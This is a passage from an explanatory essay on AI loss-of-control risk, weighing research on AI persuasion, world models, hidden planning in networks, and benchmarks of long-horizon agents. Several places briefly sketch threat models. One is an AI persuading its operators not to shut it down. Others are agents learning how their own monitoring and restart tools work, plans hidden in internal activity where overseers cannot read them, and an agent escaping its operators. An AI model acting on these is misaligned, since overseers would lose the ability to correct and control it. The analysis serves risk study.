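These tests also leave out much of what a planner needs, because they mostly measure how well a system predicts what will happen, while a planner has to predict what would happen if it took each of several actions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that around November 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts expected the systems to improve gradually and thought they were still behind the best superforecasters.

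Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a planner. If cities tend to hire more police when crime is rising, then hiring police predicts more crime, even if the extra officers reduce it. A planner that mistook this correlation for the effect of hiring would reject a policy that reduces crime.

### AI as a persuader

The second prediction was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. Persuasion matters for loss of control because an agent that can persuade its operators not to switch it off doesn't need to disable the off switch.

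Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). The researchers came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change in a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

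| Human persuaders | Effect on attitudes, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the policy positions, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

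The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write messages about as long as the debaters' and at about the same speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed attitudes more, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

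The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants chose to give to Save the Children. On average, those who talked to canvassers from a professional fundraising firm gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

The results match Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction only in part. Changing someone's opinion about a policy isn't the same as getting them to act against their interests. Donating is an action and costs money, but the sum was small and many people would gladly help a children's charity. Nobody in the study tried to persuade participants to do something clearly bad for them.

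The study undermines the reasoning behind the prediction more than the prediction itself. Narayanan and Kapoor chose persuasion and forecasting as tasks in which human limitations matter much less than in chess. But the AI persuaders won largely because they could write so much so quickly, and Telling the Future also names speed as the main advantage of AI forecasters, which can do a week's research in half an hour.

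Among people whom the researchers contacted again, typically after ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That fading would matter for a political campaign, but less for an agent that had to persuade an operator only once. But the participants were volunteers talking to strangers, and an engineer who expected an AI system to manipulate her might be harder to persuade.

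### Who decides what a system may do

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising it. They wrote in their September 2025 article that keeping AI under control without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In their view, if an AI can only recommend treatments, its power over a hospital is limited to what the doctors give it, even if it plans brilliantly.

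Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, doubts that people will be so careful about what they hand over. He mentions guided missiles and Dead Hand, a Soviet system designed to launch nuclear weapons automatically if the country's leaders were killed. He also cites the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms helped cause markets to lose more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the same crash in support of their view, because regulators responded with new curbs on trading, such as circuit breakers. Both accounts are right about the crash, since people gave the algorithms too much freedom and then corrected the mistake. They were able to correct it because the crash didn't do enough damage to prevent them.

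Good forecasts may make people more willing to delegate decisions to AI. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says some of its customers already use its AI when they make trading decisions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Such reliance can lead to passive loss of control.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan clarified in *AI as Normal Technology* that their argument about slow adoption covers jobs and the economy but not misuse, because someone who wants to use AI to cause harm doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. For misuse, they rely on strengthening society's defences and on a separate argument about whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. An agent that escaped from its operators wouldn't have to wait either. Slow institutions might limit how much power people give it, but preventing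 it from taking more would require working defences.

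## Whether capable agents must have a world model, and whether language models have one

Building capable agents without a world model looks like an unpromising defence against loss of control. The theorem by Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind implies that an agent good enough at a wide range of long tasks will have learned a world model even if nobody gave it one. The defence would otherwise have some appeal, because the agent in the off-switch example went to work every day as long as its model left out the switch.

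Researchers have long disagreed about whether capable agents need a world model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so a robot could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses. Developers have since trained many successful "model-free" agents, which learn to choose good actions but have no separate component for predicting the results. Richens and colleagues point out that an influential 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proves much less than it was supposed to. It was meant to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it, but a controller that does the same thing in every situation can count as a model. Richens and colleagues' own theorem sets a higher standard, because the agent must have learned a transition function.

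### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see the whole state, the transition probabilities never change, and some series of actions leads from any state to any other.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, either immediately, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these as sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. A goal can also offer a choice between sequences of sub-goals. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

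The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. If δ is 0.1, the agent's probability of achieving each goal must be at least 90% of the highest probability any agent could reach. If the best possible robot would get the machine repaired or reported 80% of the time, this robot must do so at least 72% of the time. The theorem makes no assumption about how developers built or trained the agent.

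### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and watching which alternative it pursues. For example, suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with probability 0.7 and then swings shut. An observer who doesn't know this probability tells the robot to push the door 10 times and gives it two ways to succeed. Either the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The robot must commit to one of them with its first action. It can't affect how often the door opens, so it can choose reliably only if it knows which result is more likely.

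| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

The better choice changes at r = 7, so an observer who sees the robot switch there can infer that the door opens about 7 times in 10. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 would have to switch at the same point, because the worse choice would put it too far below the best possible success rate. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the observer's estimate would be rougher.

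The observer can repeat this for every state, action and possible next state, and so recover the whole transition function from the agent's choices, without looking inside it. The agent's policy must therefore already contain that information. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With a failure rate of 0.1, this gives the following limits:

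| Goal depth n | Largest error if P = 0.5 | Largest error if P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.075 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.005 |

The depth of the goals matters more than the agent's success rate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but if it does so on goals of depth 1,000, the error for P = 0.5 is still at most 0.07. An agent that usually fails at long tasks therefore still needs an accurate model to succeed even that often.

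Rare events are an exception. At a depth of 100, the allowed error for an event with a probability of 0.01 is larger than the probability itself, so the agent might treat the event as impossible and still meet the theorem's conditions. The allowed error drops below 0.01 only at depths above about 220. A very capable agent could therefore still have a poor idea of how often a rare accident happens.

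The theorem also doesn't cover permanent changes, because it assumes that the agent can get back to any state. A smashed parcel or a permanent shutdown breaks that assumption. A capable agent would probably learn about such events too, but the proof doesn't establish this, and irreversible events matter most for loss of control.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

A second theorem covers agents whose goals concern only what happens immediately after their first action. An observer can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal. Suppose a robot wants a door to be open at the next step and can either push or pull. It only has to know which is more likely to work. If pushing is, the robot will push whether pushing succeeds 90% of the time or 20%.

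An agent that pursues only immediate results therefore doesn't need a world model, although it might have one anyway. This fits the proposal by Bengio and colleagues to keep planning horizons short.

### A test and an extension

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, some longer than others. Agents trained on longer records could achieve deeper goals, and the world models the researchers recovered from them were more accurate. The average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, consistent with the theorem.

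Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition that the failure rate stay below a limit on every goal. The method still recovered the transition function with a low average error, because the agents did well on average. This is encouraging for applying the result to real systems, which also perform unevenly, but the test environment had only 20 states.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removes two of the original assumptions. The first is that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. If agents may choose at random, the guarantee holds only for failure rates below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives can achieve half the best success rate without knowing anything. The guarantee is also weaker: for P = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1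 and goals of depth 201, the largest error rises from about 0.053 to about 0.079.

The other assumption is that the agent can see the whole state. Cifuentes proves that the result survives without it, even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is less impressive than it sounds because the goals still refer to the true states. The agent can do as well as possible by choosing one alternative and then moving at random until it has visited the right state often enough, and it may not notice when it has achieved its goal. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent wouldn't always need to know the underlying world. Adding a penalty for taking too long might also break the proof.

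Another of his results extends the theorem to more agents. The original proof uses goals with an enormous number of alternatives, while his version needs only goals with two. An agent can therefore be far from fully general and still have to contain a world model.

### What the theorem doesn't prove

The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. A robot could have learned good habits for every goal during training and follow them without comparing possible futures. An observer could still work out from those habits how often the door opens.

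The proof shows that an agent that achieves many goals has a world model. It doesn't show that any system with a world model is an agent, so it doesn't contradict the central claim of Bengio and colleagues.

The model doesn't have to capture every cause either. If a machine's warning light and its hot motor always appear together, an agent can do its job without knowing which causes the other. If someone replaced the light with one that flickers at random, the agent would need to know. Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent which adapts to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model. Pursuing new goals in the same environment takes less knowledge than coping with a new environment.

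The theorem has influenced how developers build agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites it as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, but also calls world modelling a crucial missing piece on the path to such agents. Both statements can be true if today's agents aren't yet general enough for the theorem to apply. That could be the case for language models, so the only way to find out what they have learned is to examine them.

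### Game boards and street maps inside networks

The best-known early evidence of an implicit world model came from the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. They could read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity as if a piece had changed colour, the network predicted moves that suited the altered board. The network had therefore learned a representation of the board and was using it, but this representation was only of the current state and was not a transition function.

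A street map is a better test because it links states by actions. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on Manhattan taxi rides written as lists of turns. The best network chose a legal turn 99% of the time. But the map that its routes implied had many impossible streets, and the network's performance collapsed when the researchers forced detours. They concluded that the network was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

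In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the same network and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of the intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from the network's internal activity at least 90% of the time. They then took cases where the taxi was next to its destination and edited this activity to represent the taxi at a different intersection, from which it would need a different turn. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network chose the right turn for the new location. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it only 8% of the time when they inserted a random intersection instead.

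The network had also learned how the streets connect, which is a transition function with intersections as states and turns as actions. The researchers inserted the signal for one intersection, gave the network a turn, and checked which intersection's signal grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 77% of streets. A separate test recovered the correct next intersection 89% of the time at places the researchers had not used to develop it.

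The network produced impossible routes at least partly because it lost track of its location. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns, so it can confuse one with another when the signal for its current location is weak. The signal weakened on long rides far from the destination. Training rides began 9 moves from their destination, but the typical distance was 32 in the test that produced the tangled map. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success in the detour test rose only from 63% to 72%, so the weak signal explains some of the failures but perhaps not all.

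They also found a separate signal for the direction of the destination, which they call a goal compass. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations. In this small network, then, researchers could remove the pursuit of a goal without removing knowledge of how the world works.

The training data made a large difference. The network with the accurate map had learned from rides that wandered at random. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in a network trained on the shortest routes, and 17% in one trained on a noisy version of them. The 2024 conclusion looks right for those two networks. Efficient routes provide much less information about the streets they avoid, and a network can predict these routes without learning most of the map.

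Another comparison by Beckmann and colleagues gives LeCun some support. They studied a smaller network that was also trained to predict its own next internal state, an aim similar to JEPA's. The researchers could recover 95% of the street connections from this network, compared with 82% from a network of the same size without this training. Next-token prediction was enough to produce a good map, but adding state prediction improved it.

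### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for world models by teaching a network a new task and seeing how it generalised. For Othello, they gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network on a small sample. Two lists of moves that lead to the same position should get the same label. A network that represents the game as board positions would learn this from few examples.

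The networks they tested tended instead to group positions that allow the same legal next moves, even when the pieces were in different places. This makes sense for a network trained only to predict legal moves, but this grouping is less useful than a model of the board, because positions with the same legal moves can lead to very different games.

They trained a network on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict orbits accurately, even in systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it on a small number of examples to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed depending on which solar systems they used. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) compares the network to Johannes Kepler, who could describe the planets' paths but could not explain them, which Isaac Newton later did. The network did not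 learn the forces even with 20 billion tokens of training data.

This network has a world model by the broad definition, since it predicts how the planets will move. But a planner would also need it to predict outcomes in situations that its training didn't cover, such as where a spacecraft would go if it fired its engine. A network that has learned separate rules of thumb for familiar orbits would probably get this wrong.

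The findings on the taxi and Othello networks conflict less than they first seem to. The taxi network also represents intersections with the same legal turns similarly, but it still distinguishes between them. Beckmann and colleagues think this grouping helps, because a network that confuses two such intersections will still make a legal turn. A network's tendency to group states by their legal moves is therefore weak evidence that it has no finer model. The failure on forces is harder to explain away and is a good reason not to infer understanding from accurate predictions alone.

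All these networks are small and learned from a single kind of data. Language models learn from far more varied text, which may push them towards more general knowledge, but it also makes what they know much harder to check. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) similarly summarises the wider research as showing that language models can represent game states and geographical coordinates, but have trouble keeping track of changes and reasoning about causes over several steps.

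### Planning by an agent with no planner

A network that represents its environment may still only react to it, without planning ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looks for planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A careless push can trap a box in a corner and make the puzzle unsolvable, so the player needs to think ahead. The agent learned by trial and error and has no separate world model, but agents of this design have done better at Sokoban than MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans explicitly.

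Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible series of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. They tested for each of these.

The researchers first trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's activity, whether the agent would later push a box off each square of the board, and in which direction. These classifiers did far better than others that saw only the board, so the network was representing its future moves. Next, they followed these representations as the network ran. In one puzzle, the agent started with a short route for a box, found it was blocked and replaced it with a longer one. It worked forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. Finally, the researchers found that they could steer the agent into carrying out a different plan by changing the representations.

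This is strong evidence that ordinary trial-and-error training can produce a planner that nobody designed. The agent also did better when it had more time to compute before moving, as one would expect of a planner, and its ability to use the extra time appeared during training at about the same time as the plans. Sokoban suits this kind of study because researchers can lay a plan out on the board square by square. A plan to persuade a customer or repair a computer network would be much harder to recognise.

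### Planning ahead in language models

LeCun objects that a pure language model produces one likely word after another without considering where they lead. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a counterexample that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The model had represented "rabbit" before it began the second line. When the researchers changed this representation, the model ended the line with a different word and also changed the words leading up to it.

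*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) turned this into a stricter test. A language model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to prepare for it (backward planning). Being able to predict the later word from the model's activity isn't enough, because researchers could also predict the future output of a program that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though the program isn't planning.

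They applied the test to five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model completes a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" instead of "a", it must already represent the later word, "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest usually wrote "an" correctly. Switching off the features that represented the later word made correct answers less likely, and strengthening them fixed many wrong ones.

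The models did much worse at planning a line of verse. The largest found a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time, and Hanna and Ameisen could make it aim for a different rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the rhyme didn't suit the new ending any better than the old one. The model mostly wrote the line without preparing for its ending, then looked back for the rhyme as it neared the end. Both kinds of planning improved with model size, but planning several words ahead remained rare.

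*Where's the Plan?* (2026) also finds that a model can contain information about a later word without that information affecting what it writes. Whether the information has an effect depends on the model's size and design, so results from one family of models may not hold for another.

The evidence suggests that language models of this size plan a little, over short distances. This conclusion can't be extended with much confidence to the largest commercial systems, which are far more capable and whose internal activity outside researchers usually can't examine. Those systems also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and can compare several plans in that text, so they might plan well in writing even if they plan poorly in their internal activity.

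Hidden planning may also become more common as training changes. A model learning to predict human text is always given the correct previous words, so it never has to continue from its own bad choices. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models may be under more pressure to plan when developers reward or penalise their complete answers, because their earlier choices then affect the result. The Sokoban agent was trained this way, and companies increasingly use similar methods to train language models to complete long tasks. More hidden planning would matter for safety because people can read a plan that a system writes down, but not one that exists only in its internal activity.

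### What avoiding explicit world models would achieve

If world models come with general competence, a developer can't avoid them by leaving out the component with that name. Under the theorem's assumptions about the environment, a world model is close to unavoidable for an agent that succeeds at a wide range of long tasks. In the experiments, small networks developed world models under some kinds of training, but a network that saw only efficient routes did not, so competence at a narrow task isn't enough.

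This weakens LeCun's contrast between language models, which he says lack an adequate world model, and the explicit planners he wants to build, and the difference may be one of accuracy and reliability. It also makes Carlsmith's conditions easier to meet by accident, because an agent could become strategically aware without anyone deciding to make it so. An agent that handles long projects in a company's computer systems has to learn how those systems respond to its actions, and the systems may include the tools its operators use to monitor and restart it.

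Bengio and colleagues can accept all of this because they object to goals, not world models. But the theorem implies that a government worried about capable planners would achieve little by banning separate world-model components, since developers could train model-free agents for the same jobs. Limiting the length and range of tasks that agents may pursue would target the conditions under which the theorem requires a world model. The ban on long-term planning agents that Cohen, Bengio, Russell and their colleagues proposed in 2024 is closer to such a limit.

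## Whether explicit world models and planners are needed to reach superintelligence

Agents that succeed at many long tasks probably need a world model, but developers may not have to build one in. They can give an agent a separate world model and a search over actions, as LeCun recommends, or keep training language models and let them learn whatever modelling and planning the work requires. Both approaches have several years of results and do well at different tasks.

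### MuZero and planning in games

Early game-playing programs planned with rules that programmers had supplied. DeepMind's AlphaZero could search through future chess positions because it came with the rules for how each piece moves. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced a successor, MuZero, that had to learn how the game works before it could plan.

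MuZero turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A learned transition function takes this state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and the points the move earns. Another function predicts which moves are promising and how well the game will probably go from that state. MuZero uses these predictions to explore a tree of possible futures, searching mostly the branches that score well. It simulated 800 continuations before each move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

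MuZero's model only has to predict rewards, good moves and the value of a position. Its hidden state doesn't have to match the real board, so it can ignore anything that doesn't affect the score. This makes the model efficient but ties it to the one objective it was trained on, whereas LeCun wants a world model that can serve many goals.

MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier system, which had no world model. MuZero needed 20 billion frames of play to reach that Atari score, or more than ten years at the console's normal speed.

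Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested how much search contributed. Longer searches made MuZero much stronger in Go but helped only slightly in Atari, where the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations. MuZero still played well when it skipped the search and took the move its network first suggested, apparently because the network had learned from the results of earlier searches. When the researchers trained a similar network on Ms. Pac-Man without a model or search, it learned more slowly and reached a much lower score. For some tasks, planning may therefore matter more while a system is learning than when it acts.

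### Practising inside a world model

DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), uses its world model only for learning. The agent has three networks: a world model that predicts what each action leads to, an actor that chooses actions, and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The actor learns from imagined sequences of 16 steps, and the critic estimates the reward beyond them. In the real environment, the agent takes the actor's choice directly, "without lookahead planning". LeCun would call the actor a Mode-1 policy trained using a world model.

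DreamerV3 did better than specialised methods across more than 150 tasks using the same settings, although it learned each task separately. It was also the first system to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. To do this, a player has to obtain 12 items in sequence, such as wood, tools and iron, in a landscape that is different in every game. Every trained DreamerV3 agent found a diamond within 100 million steps. That is about 58 days of continuous play, compared with about 20 minutes for an experienced person.

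A later version, Dreamer 4, learned to find diamonds without playing the game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave it 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It first learned to predict the video, then learned to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally practised inside its own world model. The researchers tested it on 1,000 games of an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, the harder iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%, or seven games.

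They also trained Gemma 3, a Google language model that can process images, to imitate the same players, and it made the iron pickaxe in 11% of games. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Gemma agent never practised. But the agent built on the world model was better even after imitation alone, although Gemma had learned from far more data. This is one of the few direct comparisons between the two approaches, and it favours LeCun's approach.

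Dreamer 4 also supports LeCun's claim that a system can learn most of what it needs by watching. When the researchers gave the model the players' key presses for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it predicted the effects of actions almost as well as when it had them all. On two measures of image accuracy, it achieved 85% and 100% of the improvement that the full set of key presses gave. But both Dreamers learn partly by reconstructing images, which LeCun regards as a waste of capacity, so their success is better evidence for world models in general than for JEPA.

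The researchers gave the agent a fixed series of sub-tasks leading to a diamond, so it didn't plan the route itself. Its world model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of context. This example therefore shows how an agent can use a world model to learn skills that last a few seconds or minutes, while people supply the longer plan.

### Robots that plan towards a picture

The clearest test of LeCun's approach has been on robot arms. Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from under 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with records of how the arm moved. The robot recordings included failures and had no labels for the arm's intended task.

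The system's operators give it a photograph of the result they want. It converts the photograph into an abstract description made of numbers, predicts the description that each possible movement would produce, and adds up the differences between each prediction and the goal. For example, if the goal's description were (5, 2, 1), a movement predicted to give (5, 3, 1) would score 1 and one predicted to give (4, 2, 0) would score 2, so the planner would choose the first. Real descriptions contain hundreds of thousands of numbers. The planner scores 800 random movements, draws a new set close to the best of them, and repeats this ten times before the arm moves.

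The researchers tested it in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a system that learns to imitate recorded robot movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
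| Pick up a box and put it down elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

Each figure is an average of only 20 trials, which may be why V-JEPA 2 appears to be better at moving a box than at grasping one. Still, V-JEPA 2 did at least as well as Octo on every task, in places that were not in its training data.

In the main comparison, V-JEPA 2 planned only one movement ahead, and each movement could cover at most about 13 centimetres. This causes trouble when the arm has to move away from its final position to fetch something. If a cup is on the left and belongs on the right, the first useful movement may make the scene look less like the final photograph. The researchers therefore supplied two extra photographs for the pick-and-place tasks, one of the arm grasping the object and one of the object near its destination. The planner worked towards the first photograph for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the final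 one for 4. At 16 seconds of computation per step, the 18 steps took almost five minutes.

A planner that looked further ahead wouldn't need the extra photographs, but it would have far more plans to compare. With ten candidate movements per step, there are ten plans for one step and 10¹⁸ for 18 steps. Prediction errors would also accumulate. LeCun's hierarchical planner is meant to solve this by choosing its own intermediate goals, which people had to choose for V-JEPA 2.

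### The systems of late 2026

By October 2026, Meta had a system that could work towards a single photograph. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained world models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. They found that prediction error L falls predictably with the computation C used in training:

L(C) = A × C^(α − γ ln C) + E

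A, α and γ are constants that the researchers estimate from their results, and E is the error that remains however much computation they use. Similar laws encouraged companies to build ever larger language models by letting them estimate the benefit before paying for it.

The lower error also led to better planning. In a simulated kitchen, only models with at least 2 billion parameters, trained with more than 10²² operations, could solve object-handling tasks that required looking ahead. Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. On a real robot arm, larger models succeeded more often at grasping, lifting, and picking up and placing objects. This is the best evidence so far that explicit world models could improve with scale as language models did, although a small child would find these tasks easy.

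Better design, like scale, can improve performance. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which organises its predictions around objects, succeeded in 86.1% of attempts across four families of robot-arm tasks. A newer version of V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 35.2%, and giving it Slot-JEPA's predictor, without the division into objects, raised this to 58.3%.

Other research tests whether robots need to predict the future while they act. *Fast-WAM* (2026) trains a robot to predict video and choose actions together, then skips the video prediction when the robot acts. It remained competitive with similar systems that predict the future before acting. Removing video prediction from training hurt performance much more. Like MuZero's results in Atari, this suggests that the main benefit of a world model may come during training.

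In November, however, *iWAM* (2026) found that Fast-WAM kept up on tasks and environments like those in its training but fell well behind on unfamiliar ones. A policy can store the results of past planning, but a new situation may require new planning. This result supports LeCun's argument, which has always concerned unfamiliar situations. *iWAM* also aims to avoid generating a full video of the future by training a network to extract only the information the robot needs to choose an action. The robot may therefore need foresight, but not a detailed simulation of the future.

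### Language models in games they have never seen

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general intelligence, released ARC-AGI-3, a test that also requires planning in unfamiliar situations. It consists of games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out what each action does and what counts as winning, and then plan a way to win. People can solve every game. Outside the physical world, the test comes close to measuring the abilities that LeCun says language models largely lack.

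The ARC Prize Foundation's reports give these scores for the leading systems:

| Date in 2026 | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

As far as their developers have disclosed, all three are language models without a separate world-model component. By September, the scores were some of the strongest evidence against the claim that only an explicit planner can deal with an unfamiliar environment, though in March they had looked like strong support for LeCun.

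On the same day, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. The 62.7% score comes from the Foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the information it can work with at one time. Comparing 99.9% with the 0.50% from March therefore wouldn't separate the model's improvement from the harness's. The Foundation uses the 62.7% for comparisons and says it isn't claiming that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

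The 37-point gap between the two harnesses suggests that the model's remaining failures had much to do with losing track of what it had already learned. LeCun also says that language models lack persistent memory. Here, software outside the model seems to have supplied much of what was missing, without changing how the model works.

The games are still far simpler than a kitchen. Their rules are fixed, and a failed experiment does no damage. A system that can discover the rules of a small digital world won't necessarily learn how a wet glass will slip.

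### Longer tasks and harder mathematics

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, estimates their time horizons. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

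These results are relevant to LeCun's argument about accumulating errors. Suppose that in each minute of a task, a system has the same chance of making an error it never repairs. If it succeeds half the time on a task of t minutes, that chance is 1 − 0.5^(1/t).

| System | 50% time horizon | Chance of an unrepaired error per minute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 1.1% |
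| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 0.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | at most 0.07% |

LeCun's formula is still correct, but the error rate fell more than 200-fold in about three years. By the same calculation, these systems are still far from dependable, since one with a 16-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its test has too few long tasks. The true horizon of the newest systems could be much longer, but this test can't measure it. A correction in March 2026 also lowered recent results by up to 20%, which changes the details in the table but not the trend. The tasks come mostly from software and related work, so they provide little evidence of how long a robot could work without a serious mistake.

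AI has improved just as fast at mathematics. When Epoch AI released the hardest part of FrontierMath, its set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the top score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch had corrected many faulty problems in between, so the two scores don't come from exactly the same test. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

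These achievements challenge LeCun's view less than ARC-AGI-3 does, because he makes an exception for mathematics and coding. But they show that this exception covers a lot of work.

### Giving a language model a simulator

If language models lack foresight, developers could try giving them a world model to consult. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested this on nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. In computer simulations, the models had to cross a frozen lake without falling in, find their way around a building, move objects with a robot arm, and solve Sokoban puzzles.

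The simulator was as accurate as possible. Whenever a model used it to test an action, the researchers made an exact copy of the environment and tried the action there. They compared how well the models performed when they could use the simulator and when they had not been told about it.

| Model | Success without simulator | Success with simulator | Tasks in which it used the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
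| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
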